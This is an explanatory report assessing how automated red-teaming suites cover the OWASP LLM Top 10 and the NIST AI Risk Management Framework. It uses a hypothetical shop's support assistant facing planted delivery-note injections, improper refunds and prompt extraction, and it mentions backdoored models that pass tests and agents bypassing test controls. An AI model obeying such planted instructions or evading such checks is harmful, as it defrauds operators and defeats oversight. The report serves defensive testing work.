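Attacks can still reveal things that a review overlooks. A reviewer might have assumed, for example, that the payment code enforced the limit on total refunds for the kettle. The two methods also produce different kinds of evidence. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, argues in the ReversingLabs article that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent generates it afresh in every run. He therefore favours investing in quick feedback instead of more controls. This variability also makes a missing permission more reassuring than a series of refusals. An assistant that refuses 40 improper refunds may grant the next one, but an account without the right to delete orders can't delete them in any run.

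Improper output handling is a fault in the software that receives the model's text. Suppose the shop's employees read customer conversations on an internal web page that treats the assistant's words as code. Text written by the model could then run in an employee's browser, but a test customer in the chat never sees that page. Promptfoo's guide to the OWASP list gives a sample test for this risk, which prompts the target to generate a web page and fails it if the output contains a script tag, which marks the start of program code. This test would fail an application that safely displayed the tag as ordinary text, and would pass one with the dangerous staff page if the model happened not to write a tag.

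To check this risk properly, someone has to list every place the output goes, such as browsers, log viewers, emails and database queries, and examine how each handles it. If the shop then added the staff page to the suite's configuration, the suite could open the page in a browser and check whether any code runs, which would test the risk directly instead of by proxy.

HackerDNA considers seven of the ten risks familiar web-security problems in a new form. It compares excessive agency to privilege escalation, where someone gains rights they shouldn't have, and vector weaknesses to a failure to keep customers' data separate. If that is right, the shop's security reviewers can cover much of what a chat test misses, even if they know little about language models.

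### Promptfoo's OWASP preset, risk by risk

Promptfoo's OWASP preset is a single setting that switches on a group of plugins. Promptfoo describes the result as a "comprehensive report card" that lists the ten vulnerabilities with their severities, but the evidence behind the entries varies a great deal.

For prompt injection, Promptfoo generates hostile messages and can rewrite them using known jailbreak patterns. This tests the risk directly, but only through the entry points that the user connects. Promptfoo also has a plugin for indirect injection, but the user must specify which part of the model's input holds untrusted text, which in the shop's case is the delivery note. The 2026 entry also covers instructions hidden in images, audio and an assistant's long-term memory. To test for instructions that survive in memory, the suite would also need to open a second conversation and check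 whether the first one still affected it.

Promptfoo's plugins for personal data correspond fairly closely to the OWASP risk of sensitive information disclosure. One tests direct requests for the data, another tests attempts to obtain it by deception, a third checks for leaks from one user's session into another's, and a fourth checks for unauthorised access to databases. For other secrets, such as sales figures, the user can write a plugin with its own attack instructions and grading rule.

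The tests grouped under excessive agency match that risk less closely. Some check whether the assistant stays within its role and respects access rights, but others check whether it imitates another person or brand, drifts from its main purpose, or accepts a user's false assumptions. A chatbot with no tools could fail the imitation test, and its report would list the failure under excessive agency. The shop would want to know about the imitation, but it wouldn't learn anything about the refund tool from this failure.

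The hallucination plugin tests for misinformation by sending requests that contain known inaccuracies and checking whether the assistant accepts them. For testing particular facts, Promptfoo recommends its ordinary evaluation tool instead, with questions whose correct answers the user supplies. For the shop, a few dozen questions about the 30-day return period would probably be more useful than the plugin, because they cover the facts customers rely on.

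Another plugin tries to extract the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. The user has to supply that prompt, presumably so that the grader can recognise it in a reply. The plugin fits the 2025 category of system prompt leakage. OWASP has since renamed that category hidden context exposure and widened it to include retrieved policy text, descriptions of the assistant's tools and rules about how it works. The wider scope matters because attackers increasingly map an application's logic and tools before they strike, as Meiri (2026) observes in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, written for the internet company Akamai.

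A successful extraction isn't always serious, though. Invicti reports that the entry's severity scale runs from informational to critical, and the shop loses nothing if the assistant reveals an instruction to be polite. OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover everything in the hidden context, so a database password in the instructions is a problem even when every extraction attempt fails. A reviewer can find the password by reading the instructions.

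Vector and embedding weaknesses affect a common method of searching documents by meaning. The application converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding or vector, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. It then retrieves the documents whose numbers are closest to those of the question. Promptfoo's guide lists tests for access control, indirect prompt injection and poisoned documents under this heading. But according to Respan, OWASP distinguishes these weaknesses from prompt injection because the attacks exploit the search itself, and many work even if the retrieved text contains no instructions.

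In one such weakness, the application searches every customer's documents and only then removes those the user isn't allowed to see. The number of results or the search time can then reveal that a hidden document exists. Promptfoo's access-control plugins could catch another customer's document in a reply, but a grader that checks only replies would miss these signs. This hardly matters for the shop as long as it indexes only public help pages, but it would matter more if the shop added past customer conversations to the index.

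For unbounded consumption, Promptfoo has a plugin that tries to get the model stuck repeating itself. Promptfoo also suggests repeating tests to see whether the application limits the rate of requests, and checking that a reply stays under 1,000 characters. But reply length is an unreliable guide to cost. Eilon Cohen, head of research at Pillar Security, points out in the ReversingLabs article that one request can set off dozens or hundreds of background operations and still end in a one-line reply. The tester therefore needs the usage records, and someone has to confirm that limits on spending and on the agent's steps exist. The tests themselves also cost money, so the shop should set a spending limit before running them.

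For supply chain risks, Promptfoo recommends running the same tests on the old and new versions of a model before an upgrade. This is good practice, but a change in behaviour may come from an ordinary update, so it doesn't prove tampering. Promptfoo also offers ModelAudit, which scans model files for malicious code and backdoors. It checks part of the risk directly, without attacking the application. If the shop rents its model over the internet, it has no file to scan and can only question the supplier. The supplier's documentation describes where the model came from but doesn't guarantee it, so the shop should also ask about signatures and integrity checks.

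Data and model poisoning is the risk that the preset's tests match least well. Promptfoo says it can't directly prevent poisoning of training data but offers to detect the effects. Its tests for this risk check for harmful content, acceptance of users' false assumptions, and invented information, but unpoisoned models regularly fail such tests too. If the support assistant wrongly promises 60 days for returns, the most likely causes are an outdated help page or a guess by the model.

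An example with made-up numbers shows how little such a test reveals. If 1 in 100 applications contained poisoned data, and 60% of poisoned applications and 50% of clean ones failed the test, then 60 poisoned applications and 4,950 clean ones would fail out of every 10,000. A failed test would raise the probability of poisoning from 1% to about 1.2%, and a pass would lower it to about 0.8%. The true rates are unknown, but any test that clean applications often fail will have this problem.

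Poisoned models can also pass automated tests. An attacker can design a backdoor to stay inactive until a particular phrase appears, so a model with a backdoor may answer thousands of test questions normally. HackerDNA therefore considers behavioural tests alone to be weak assurance against poisoning.

Promptfoo has a better test for one kind of poisoning, though its guide describes it under vector weaknesses. A utility produces altered versions of a company's documents, the company adds them to its knowledge base, and the suite checks whether the application repeats the false content. The shop could use a test copy of its help pages to learn what would happen if someone tampered with them. It would need to review the pages' edit history and check who can edit them to find out whether anyone has already done so.

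### The same number for different risks

On 8 September 2026, five weeks after the new list came out, Promptfoo's guide still presented the 2025 edition as current. LLM03 is supply chain in that edition but excessive agency in the 2026 edition. A customer who checked a report in the old numbering against the new list might see a result for LLM03 and conclude that somebody had tested the refund tool.

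Other numbers have changed meaning even more. LLM06 meant sensitive information disclosure in the 2023 list and excessive agency in 2025, and it now means unbounded consumption. Prompt injection is the only risk that has kept its number in all three editions. Reports that customers have already filed will keep the old labels even if the toolmaker updates its preset.

OWASP's identifiers include the year, as in "LLM03:2026", so copying the whole identifier makes it clear which edition is meant. According to Invicti, an appendix to the 2026 list maps the ten risks to nine other frameworks and refers to a fixed version of each. Toolmakers could also specify versions in their reports with very little effort.

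The contents of several categories have also changed. Prompt injection now includes instructions hidden in images and sound. Data and model poisoning includes misusing fine-tuning (further training) to remove a model's safeguards. Improper output handling includes insecure code written by AI assistants. If a toolmaker updated its category labels but kept its old tests, its reports would look up to date even though the tests missed all of these risks. A customer therefore has to ask for the names of the tests as well as the edition of the OWASP list.

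### OWASP's four phases of red-teaming

OWASP's separate GenAI Red Teaming Guide, published in January 2025, divides testing into four phases. Promptfoo offers a preset for each phase and another that it says automates testing across all four. An automated test suite can contribute to every phase, but it does a smaller share of the work in later phases, which focus less on the model and more on the people who use it.

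The first phase examines the model itself, including bias, harmful output and resistance to manipulation. Automated suites work well here because they can send thousands of prompts to one model and compare the results with another's. The second phase examines the safeguards around the model, such as content filters, access controls and retrieval security. A suite can test most of these through the application if the company sets up accounts with different access rights. Attacks sent only from one test customer's account can't reveal what the assistant would show an employee.

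The third phase covers the whole system, including its suppliers, its resource limits and the barriers that isolate it from other systems. A test suite can find some failures in this phase, but it can't confirm from a chat that the barriers exist. The 2026 list also recommends checking, without staging an attack, whether an agent can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. An agent that meets all three conditions is in danger. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", and HackerDNA describes it as the most useful idea in the release for working testers. The shop's assistant meets the first two conditions because it reads orders and delivery notes. Whether it meets the third depends on details such as whether it can send emails.

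Removing one of the trifecta's three elements doesn't close the path to high-impact attacks on an agent that handles money, although HackerDNA claims it does. The trifecta describes how data gets stolen, but an assistant that can't contact anyone outside the shop can still pay a dishonest customer two refunds for one kettle. A reviewer who checked only for the trifecta would miss this problem, while the automated refund attack would reveal it.

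The fourth phase covers the application in use, including how people interact with it, how several agents affect one another, and whether users trust it too much. An automated suite can simulate a manipulative customer, but it can't show how the shop's employees respond when the assistant gives them bad advice. Promptfoo has an "overreliance" plugin, but it tests whether a model accepts a user's mistaken assumptions. In this phase, over-reliance would more naturally mean that people accept the model's mistakes, and measuring that requires observing people.

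### What "covers the OWASP Top 10" can mean

The claim is true in a weak sense if the suite has at least one test that its maker has assigned to each of the ten categories in a stated edition. It is false if it implies that the suite can determine whether an application has each of the ten weaknesses. According to the table, automated tests measure two of the ten risks directly and three only by proxy. Even the direct tests cover only the attacks and questions in the suite.

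A total such as "nine out of ten passed" is therefore nearly meaningless. It gives the same weight to a pass on prompt injection, which may follow hundreds of relevant attacks, and a pass on poisoning, which may follow hundreds of questions about something else. It also leaves out what happened after the assistant failed. The project leaders' main advice in the 2026 list is to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool, and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools it. If the payment code blocks a 500-euro refund that the assistant approved, the application has done what OWASP recommends, but a grader that checks only the reply will still record a failure.

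Respan advises testers to connect each category to a specific feature of the application, sort the tests by the access they need, and report anything they didn't test as untested. Respan has an interest in this advice because it advertises its own software as reporting results this way. The advice is still sound, and the shop can follow it with any tool or a spreadsheet.

The shop might report under LLM01:2026 that the suite tried 200 planted delivery notes and the assistant obeyed three. Under LLM03:2026, it might give the result of the refund attacks, the name of the engineer who checked the refund tool's permissions, and the date of that check. Under LLM05:2026, it might report that nobody tested for poisoned training data, that the model's supplier answered written questions about it, and that two employees can edit the help pages. A customer's security team could act on this report,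 though it would look less impressive than a card with ten green ticks.

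## What does NIST guidance ask for, and how much of it do test suites supply?

Most items in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework describe work that an organisation does, such as deciding how much risk it will accept or having someone independent review its tests. OWASP's ten risks, in contrast, are weaknesses of an application, so a tester can at least look for each of them. The support assistant's chat replies can't by themselves show whether the organisation has done the work NIST describes. A red-teaming run can still supply some of the evidence, though the amount varies by item.

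### The four functions

The tools cite NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of the framework that lists its desired outcomes. It has 72 numbered items under four functions: 19 under Govern, 18 under Map, 22 under Measure and 13 under Manage.

Govern covers an organisation's rules, responsibilities and culture. For the shop, this would mean making a named manager responsible for the assistant's refunds, training the staff who supervise it, and planning for a failure at the model's supplier. NIST intends this function to apply throughout the other three.

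Map establishes the context before measurement begins. The shop writes down what the assistant is for, who will use it, which parts come from suppliers, the possible consequences of mistakes and how much risk it will tolerate. By the end, NIST expects an organisation to know enough to make an initial decision on whether to build or deploy the system. For example, the shop might conclude that a web form could handle refunds well enough.

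Measure covers testing before launch and regularly afterwards. Under Manage, the organisation responds to the results by ranking the risks, deciding whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one, and preparing for incidents. Correcting the payment code that allowed two refunds for one kettle belongs under Manage, as does adding a switch that disables the refund tool.

Eight of the 22 Measure items contain the words "as identified in the map function", so their content depends on the risks the organisation found earlier. Measure 2.7, for example, covers evaluating the system's security and resilience, which for the shop has to include testing hostile delivery notes, because customers write the notes and the assistant reads them. A suite that starts from its own catalogue of attacks may not include such a test unless somebody at the shop has thought of it first.

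The framework deals with organisations partly because NIST wrote it for AI systems of every kind, including classifiers and recommenders as well as generative models. A rule about how to answer a customer would not fit a system that recommends films. NIST also leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable. Measure 2.6 comes closest to a pass mark, since the organisation should demonstrate that the system is safe, that it can fail safely and that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance. The shop might set that tolerance at 200 euros a month in improper refunds, but a toolmaker has no way to look that figure up. Many other items concern records, and 15 of the 22 Measure items mention documentation.

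Organisations can also leave out items without breaking a rule, because NIST states that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist". For the same reason, a supplier does not meet a standard by covering every item in its report.

### How far the revision has got

All of these numbers come from version 1.0 of the framework, which NIST is revising. In June 2026 the framework's home page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, announced the revision without giving a date or describing the changes. In July NIST stated only that a revised version was in progress, in a notice above its list of items. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that the agency last changed on 30 September 2026, still lists the framework under its old name.

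On 7 April 2026, NIST also released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. A profile is a version of the framework for one setting or technology. The online Playbook, which suggests actions for each item, will change only after the framework does. Until the framework changes, version 1.0 is the text to check a report against. As with OWASP's list, a report should specify which version it uses, because the numbering may change.

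### What the Generative AI Profile adds

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known as the Generative AI Profile or AI 600-1, applies the framework to systems that generate text, images and other content. It describes 12 risks that such systems create or make worse. Five mainly concern harmful output: confabulation (false statements presented with confidence); dangerous, violent or hateful content; obscene or abusive content; harmful bias and homogenisation; and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Four more are data privacy, intellectual property, information security and information integrity (which includes the spread of disinformation). The last three are environmental impacts, "human-AI configuration" (which includes people trusting a system too much) and "value chain and component integration" (which covers parts from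 suppliers that an organisation hasn't properly vetted).

Three of the support assistant's four failures fit clearly within NIST's 12 risks. The invented returns period is a confabulation, the leaked address is a privacy failure, and the planted instruction comes under information security, where NIST describes indirect prompt injection. The unearned refund is harder to place because none of the risks is specifically about an application misusing its own tools, although NIST includes "autonomous agents" in a long list of security threats under Measure 2.7. NIST limited the profile to risks for which it had evidence in 2024. A shop that planned its tests around the 12 risks could therefore overlook unearned refunds, which cost it money.

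The profile also suggests actions for many of the framework's items. The public working group behind it concentrated on governance, testing before deployment, incident disclosure and content provenance, meaning records of where content came from and who changed it. Four of the nine actions suggested under Measure 2.7 deal at least partly with provenance, which matters little to a shop that answers questions about kettles. One of the nine is red-teaming to assess resistance to attacks such as prompt injection and data poisoning.

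NIST also recommends red-teaming under Measure 2.10, to find leaks of training data and of personal or confidential information. Under Measure 2.6, an organisation should regularly evaluate whether users can get round its safety measures. Test suites often check for both problems, and may do so well.

NIST also recommends several actions around the test itself, including setting minimum thresholds as part of the launch decision, documenting the instructions given to red-teamers, and sharing results with whoever can approve the release. Another is measuring how often an organisation carries out the recommendations from its security checks. If a suite finds the double refund and nobody changes the payment code, the shop does poorly on that measure even though the test worked.

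### Who should do the red-teaming

NIST largely describes red-teaming as something people do. Its suggested actions under Measure 1.1 and 1.3 list red-teaming as an example of a "structured human feedback" exercise and recommend verifying that participants aren't directly involved in developing the same model. A developer who runs Promptfoo, reads the results and corrects their own assistant's instructions would be doing useful work but wouldn't satisfy that recommendation.

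The profile's appendix on red-teaming allows more use of software. It covers red-teaming by the public, by experts in the relevant field, by both together, and by people working with generative AI. For the shop, the relevant expert might be the employee who has handled refund disputes for ten years. NIST says that AI-led red-teaming can cost less than using people alone, and that people and AI may be better at bringing out different kinds of harm. It also wants red teams to understand the setting in which people will use the system, and advises further analysis of their findings before an organisation bases decisions on them.

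In the same appendix, NIST warns that existing pre-deployment tests may be inadequate, unsystematic or unlike the conditions of actual use. It adds that jailbreaking tests in particular may not systematically assess whether a system is valid and reliable. This is a fair criticism of much automated red-teaming, since an assistant could refuse all 40 improper refunds and still give ordinary customers the wrong returns period. NIST's first suggested action under Measure 2.5, which covers validity and reliability, is to avoid drawing general conclusions about a system from narrow or anecdotal tests.

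Averages can mislead too. *Measure*, the part of NIST's Playbook on testing, recommends looking beyond measures that average across test cases and focusing on pockets of failure that could be costly. Suppose a suite runs 500 tests on the support assistant and reports a pass rate of 98%. The shop would probably tolerate the ten failures if they were trivial and scattered, but would probably switch off the refund tool if all ten were improper refunds.

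NIST's Playbook also recommends considering whether the testing process gives people an incentive to find risks, and whether testers have enough independence and resources. These recommendations apply to a toolmaker as much as to an internal team, so the shop has a reason to ask who owns the test suite and whether that owner also sells the model.

### Testing the test

In Measure 2.13, NIST asks organisations to evaluate how effective their own test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) processes are. The profile contains a more demanding version, in which organisations create measurement error models for the metrics they use before deployment, to show that each metric measures the concept it is meant to measure. NIST also asks organisations to estimate and document biases and statistical variation in their metrics and in human feedback exercises.

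A measurement error model describes how a recorded figure can differ from the truth. For the shop's result, "Refund abuse: 6 of 40 goals reached", the model would need to cover at least three things.

The first is whether the figure measures what the shop cares about. If the shop wants to know how much money it could lose, a count of goals is a crude substitute, because one successful attack might cost 5 euros and another 85. The total of improper refunds in the test ledger might be a better metric. The second is the grader's bias. A grader that can't see the ledger will keep missing unmentioned refunds however many tests the suite runs. The third is variation between runs, since the same attacks might reach four goals tomorrow and nine the day after.

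The shop could check all this without advanced statistics. An employee could compare a sample of the graded conversations with the ledger, count the grader's false passes and false failures, and repeat the whole run several times to see how much the total changes. A toolmaker can help by testing its graders on its own examples, but those won't include the shop's refund rules. Checking results this way is probably the most useful of NIST's suggestions for anyone who relies on automated results, and the one least related to running more attacks.

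### Promptfoo's page beside NIST's text

Promptfoo offers a preset for the whole Measure function and lets users select individual items by number. Promptfoo's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* explains what the items mean and which plugins run under each. The version of 26 July 2026 describes 21 of NIST's 22 Measure items. It omits Measure 1.3, which calls for regular assessments to involve independent assessors or internal experts who didn't build the system.

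Eight of the 21 descriptions differ substantially from NIST's text. The table paraphrases both.

| Item | NIST's text | Promptfoo's description | Tests that Promptfoo assigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | Monitoring of the system and its components in production | Regular evaluation for safety risks | Excessive agency, misinformation |
| 2.6 | Regular safety evaluation, with remaining risk within tolerance and safe failure | Potential for misuse and abuse | Weapons, unsafe practices |
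| 2.8 | Risks associated with transparency and accountability | Privacy and data protection | Access control |
| 2.9 | Explaining, validating and documenting the model, and interpreting its output in context | Assessment and documentation of "risk values" | Excessive agency |
| 2.13 | Effectiveness of the testing metrics and processes | Effectiveness of transparency methods and tools | Excessive agency |
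| 4.1 | Ways of measuring risk that fit the setting, with advice from experts and users | Ways for users to report problems | Excessive agency, misinformation |
| 4.2 | Input from experts on whether results show consistent performance | Changes in performance, based on consultation | Excessive agency, misinformation |
| 4.3 | Changes in performance, based on consultation and field data | Changes in performance, connected to business value or sustainability | Excessive agency, misinformation |

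Promptfoo seems to have put some of the descriptions under the wrong numbers. Its version of 2.4 resembles the beginning of NIST's 2.6, its 4.2 resembles NIST's 4.3, and its 4.1 repeats its own 3.3. Promptfoo may have worked from an inaccurate summary or from one of the several drafts NIST published before the final framework. A customer with a Promptfoo report who looks up one of these numbers in NIST's text will find a different subject.

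The most serious example is NIST's Measure 2.4, which covers monitoring the assistant while it serves real customers. A shop that selects it in Promptfoo gets simulated attacks, perhaps weeks before launch, and could then report a result for production monitoring without monitoring anything. The tests may be good, but they would be better evidence for Measure 2.6. Similarly, the access-control tests under Measure 2.8 are a sensible way to look for the leaked order, but they don't show who at the shop is accountable for the leak.

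Promptfoo's descriptions that match NIST's more closely often leave out the part that a test suite can't provide. For Measure 1.1, Promptfoo omits NIST's request to start with the most significant risks and to document any that the organisation won't or can't measure. For Measure 2.5, it omits the request to document how far the results apply beyond the conditions in which developers built the system. These omissions shorten the text but also make the items sound more like tests.

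Promptfoo correctly describes Measure 2.11 as the evaluation of fairness and bias, but assigns it tests for harassment, hate and insults instead. A shop's assistant can be polite to every customer and still refuse refunds more often to those who write in poor English. To detect this, the shop would have to send the same request in different writing styles and compare the outcomes. NIST's suggested actions for 2.11 include comparing groups in this way, on both the quality of service and how the system allocates it.

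Promptfoo's description of Measure 2.1 is also close to NIST's. The measure concerns keeping a record of test sets, metrics and tools, but the plugins that Promptfoo assigns to it try to extract personal data. The assistant could resist them even if nobody at the shop had kept the records.

Promptfoo also reuses tests across items. It assigns tests to 20 items, and the plugin for excessive agency appears under 13 of them. For four items (2.3, 2.5, 2.9 and 2.13), it is the only plugin. A single result from this plugin, whether a clean pass or a failure such as the double refund, could therefore count towards 13 items. Adding up the items would count the same evidence several times, so the list of 19 plugins is more informative than the total, as with the OWASP preset.

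Promptfoo acknowledges some of these limits. It says that environmental impact under Measure 2.12 requires infrastructure monitoring, feedback processes under 3.3 require organisational procedures, and business value under 4.3 requires knowledge of the business. It also advises users to combine automated tests with manual review and user feedback, and to work across all four of the framework's functions. The advice is sound, but the list of exceptions should also include production monitoring, accountability and the evaluation of the tests themselves, which need just as much work outside the suite.

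The exceptions also conflict with the rest of the page. Promptfoo assigns attack tests to 3.3 and 4.3 even though it acknowledges that both need something more, and NIST's 4.3 doesn't include business value. Elsewhere Promptfoo says that the full preset "tests your AI system against all NIST AI RMF measurement criteria", which its own list of exceptions contradicts. It also refers to "compliance" with the framework, which is voluntary. Promptfoo could correct most of this by copying NIST's wording and marking the items where its tests supply only background evidence.

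### What one run gives the shop

A test run can contribute to more of NIST's items than this criticism might suggest, as long as the shop doesn't treat a contribution as completing the item. The next table uses NIST's own wording and assumes that the shop ran the refund attacks and the planted delivery notes against a test copy of the assistant and saved the results.

| Measure item | What the run supplies | What is still missing |
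|---|---|---|
| 2.1 Documented tests, metrics and tools | Attacks, settings, grading instructions and results | The version of the assistant, the tools it could use, and the reasons for choosing these tests |
| 2.4 Monitoring in production | Attacks to repeat after each update, and graders that staff might reuse on live replies | Records of real refunds and complaints, and someone who checks them |
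| 2.7 Security and resilience | Attacks that worked, with the number of attempts | A review of code, accounts and suppliers, and evidence that the shop can recover from an attack |
| 2.8 Transparency and accountability | The instructions given to the attacker model | Names of the people responsible, and a clear account for customers of what the assistant may decide |
| 2.9 An explained, validated and documented model | Examples of good and bad replies | The supplier's documentation, the shop's own instructions and sources, and guidance for staff on how to read the output |
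| 2.13 Effectiveness of the testing | Graded conversations that people can recheck | A comparison with the ledger, repeated runs, and an estimate of what the tests miss |

The run is most useful for Measure 2.7, where the attacks are the evidence, but it covers security better than resilience. Because the shop resets its test data between attempts, the run doesn't show whether the shop could detect 50 fraudulent refunds, stop the assistant and recover the money. To test that, the shop would have to leave the damage in place and ask its staff to deal with it.

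Measure 2.1 takes the least work to complete because the suite already produces most of the record. The organization only has to keep that record and add a page about what it tested and why. In the Playbook, NIST suggests documenting the testing done, including whether it was manual or automated. A reader of the record could then answer many of the questions that Feffer and colleagues recommended asking about any red-teaming exercise.

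Running the suite every week would be repeated testing rather than monitoring under Measure 2.4. It would still be useful, because it could reveal that a supplier's update had made the assistant easier to manipulate. But the suite's test customers only follow its instructions, so the weekly runs would miss real customers starting to ask about a product the help pages don't mention.

Measure 1.1 asks for a record of the risks that nobody measured, which gives the shop a simple way to acknowledge these gaps. The Playbook adds that the organisation should justify each omission. For poisoned training data, the shop's reason would be that it rents the model and can't inspect it.

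A test suite does not complete any of the 50 items in the other three functions by itself, but its results can inform some of the decisions involved. After seeing that six refund goals were reached, the manager might lower the assistant's limit from 100 euros to 20 or require an employee's approval. Those decisions come under Manage, and their record should include the manager's name and reasons as well as the test result.

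### NIST's other documents on attacks and testing

The AI RMF and its profile give little detail on how to describe an attack or build a test. NIST covers these subjects in other publications, several of which are still drafts.

AI 100-2, last issued in 2025, classifies attacks on machine-learning systems and gives them common names. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft report, SP 2400-102e2026, that focuses on countermeasures and on attacks against agents. It appears to succeed AI 100-2, although NIST's announcement doesn't mention the earlier document. The draft sorts attacks by the stage of the system's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also includes a new index of attacks on agents. NIST set 18 December 2026 as the deadline for comments.

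These distinctions would improve the shop's test report, which lists "Prompt injection: 3 of 200" without describing the attacker. The shop could specify a customer who can write a delivery note, can't see the assistant's instructions and wants a second refund. Another company could then judge whether its own application faces the same attacker. But a taxonomy of attacks doesn't show how often each one succeeds or how many attempts a fair test needs.

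AI 800-2, which NIST released as a draft in early 2026, covers automated benchmarks for language models. It is therefore most relevant to a suite's stored attacks and less relevant to an attacker model that adapts.

The TEVV-Athlon framework, another draft, is closer to what the shop needs. A notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), identifies it as NIST AI 200-2 and describes a four-stage method for building evaluations around an organisation's own objectives instead of using the same tests for everyone. NIST (2026) accepted comments from 7 August to 6 October and asked, among other things, which kinds of testing the draft fails to address and whether the method would be useful for new types of system. The shop could adopt the basic idea immediately by starting with its refund rules and choosing tests to match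 them before looking at any preset.

Testing an agent can cause damage. NIST and two other US agencies have issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices are for developers of the most advanced models, whose agents may bypass a test's controls without being told to. The recommended steps include watching for unexpected activity and confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work. A shop faces a smaller version of this problem if its test copy can still access the real payment account. Before the first attack, someone should try an ordinary refund in the test copy and check that no money leaves the bank.

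## How often are automated graders right?

NIST asks organisations to work out how far their test metrics can differ from the truth, and in an automated red-teaming run much of the error can come from the grader. Published accuracy figures range from above 90% to little better than chance. Much of this variation seems to come from which responses the researchers chose, how people labelled them and how common real failures were. An accuracy figure on a toolmaker's website is therefore a weak guide to the same grader's accuracy on the shop's refund tests.

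### Comparing a grader with people

Researchers check a grader by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a sample of responses. Suppose the shop runs 1,000 attacks on its support assistant and 20 of them (2%) succeed. The table shows the results for a grader that catches 85% of the successful attacks and passes 95% of the harmless responses.

| | Real success | Harmless response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
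| Grader flags it | 17 | 49 | 66 |
| Grader passes it | 3 | 931 | 934 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the grader flags, here 17 of 20, or 85%. Specificity is the share of harmless responses that it passes, here 931 of 980, or 95%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here only 17 of 66, or about 26%.

The grader's accuracy, the share of all responses it marks correctly, is 94.8%. But a grader that passed every response would score 98% on this run without finding any successes. Researchers therefore often report a measure that corrects for the agreement expected by chance. The most common one, Cohen's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the grader and the human labellers had flagged responses at random, each at their actual rates, they would have agreed on about 91.66% of them. Kappa is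 the actual agreement above that level divided by the maximum possible agreement above it, which is (94.8 − 91.66) / (100 − 91.66), or about 0.38.

In *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, 18 bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 responses, and their labels agreed with those of a GPT-4o grader with an average kappa of 0.64. *IndicSafe* suggests that many of the disagreements were borderline cases, but giving partial credit for near misses raised kappa only to 0.67, which leaves most of the disagreement unexplained.

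### When people disagree about the labels

All these measures treat the human label as the truth. The payment ledger shows whether the shop refunded too much for a kettle, but whether a reply is "harmful" is often a matter of opinion. The *DICES Dataset* (2023) keeps individual ratings, so researchers can study such disagreements and compare groups of raters by gender and ethnicity. In one part, 123 people rated each of 350 conversations.

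*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) modelled each rater's labels separately to find out why they differed. Some raters had misread the task and judged the whole conversation instead of only the model's last reply. Others applied stricter standards, such as marking a reply unsafe because it changed the subject without clearly refusing, or because it asked a follow-up question that encouraged the user to discuss a controversial topic. Clearer instructions could correct the misreading, but raters would still have different standards, and a majority vote would hide the minority's view.

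Researchers also define a successful attack differently. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of graders in red-teaming, counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions were incomplete or wouldn't work. StrongReject, a grader from jailbreak research, instead rates how specific and convincing an answer is, so it may give a low score to a vague attempt that the study would count as a success. Both definitions are valid, so an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which one the labellers used.

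Mistakes in the labels also limit how well a grader can score. If 5% of the human labels are wrong, a perfect grader scores 95%, and a grader that scores higher must repeat some of the labellers' mistakes. The effect can be larger when successes are rare. Suppose people mislabel 1% of the shop's 980 harmless responses as successes. The labelled set then contains about 30 successes instead of 20, and a perfect grader, which flags only the 20 real ones, appears to have a sensitivity of 67%.

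### Why most flags can be false

The shop's grader has low precision because there are so many harmless responses it can wrongly flag. If half of the 1,000 attacks had succeeded, the same grader would have flagged 450 responses, 425 of them correctly, for a precision of 94%. Researchers often test graders on sets with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, so the precision they measure won't carry over to an application that resists most attacks.

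Harmful messages are usually even rarer in live traffic. Suppose a large company screens a million messages, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. Its safety evaluator has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, so it flags 900 harmful messages, misses 100, and wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only 900 of the 10,890 flags, or about 8%, are correct. At one minute per flag, staff would need more than 180 hours to review them all. If the company blocked flagged messages automatically, it would block about 11 harmless messages for every harmful one.

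The company would gain much more from better specificity than from better sensitivity. If specificity rose to 99.9%, about 47% of flags would be correct. Perfect sensitivity would raise that share only to about 9% if specificity didn't change.

### Estimating the true success rate

The shop's grader flagged 6.6% of responses although only 2% of the attacks succeeded. If the shop knows the grader's error rates, it can work back to the true rate. The flagged responses consist of real successes that the grader caught and harmless responses that it flagged by mistake:

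flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

flagged rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the shop, this is (0.066 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.016 / 0.80 = 0.02, or 2%. The formula corrects the overall rate but can't identify which 17 of the 66 flags are real.

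Epidemiologists use this formula, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator after a 1978 paper, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model graders. The formula doesn't require the labelled sample to have the same share of successes as the test run. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) varied that share and found that the formula's average bias stayed below 0.007. A rival method that calibrates the grader's numerical scores was off by as much as 0.14 when the shares differed, though it otherwise needed fewer labels for the same precision.

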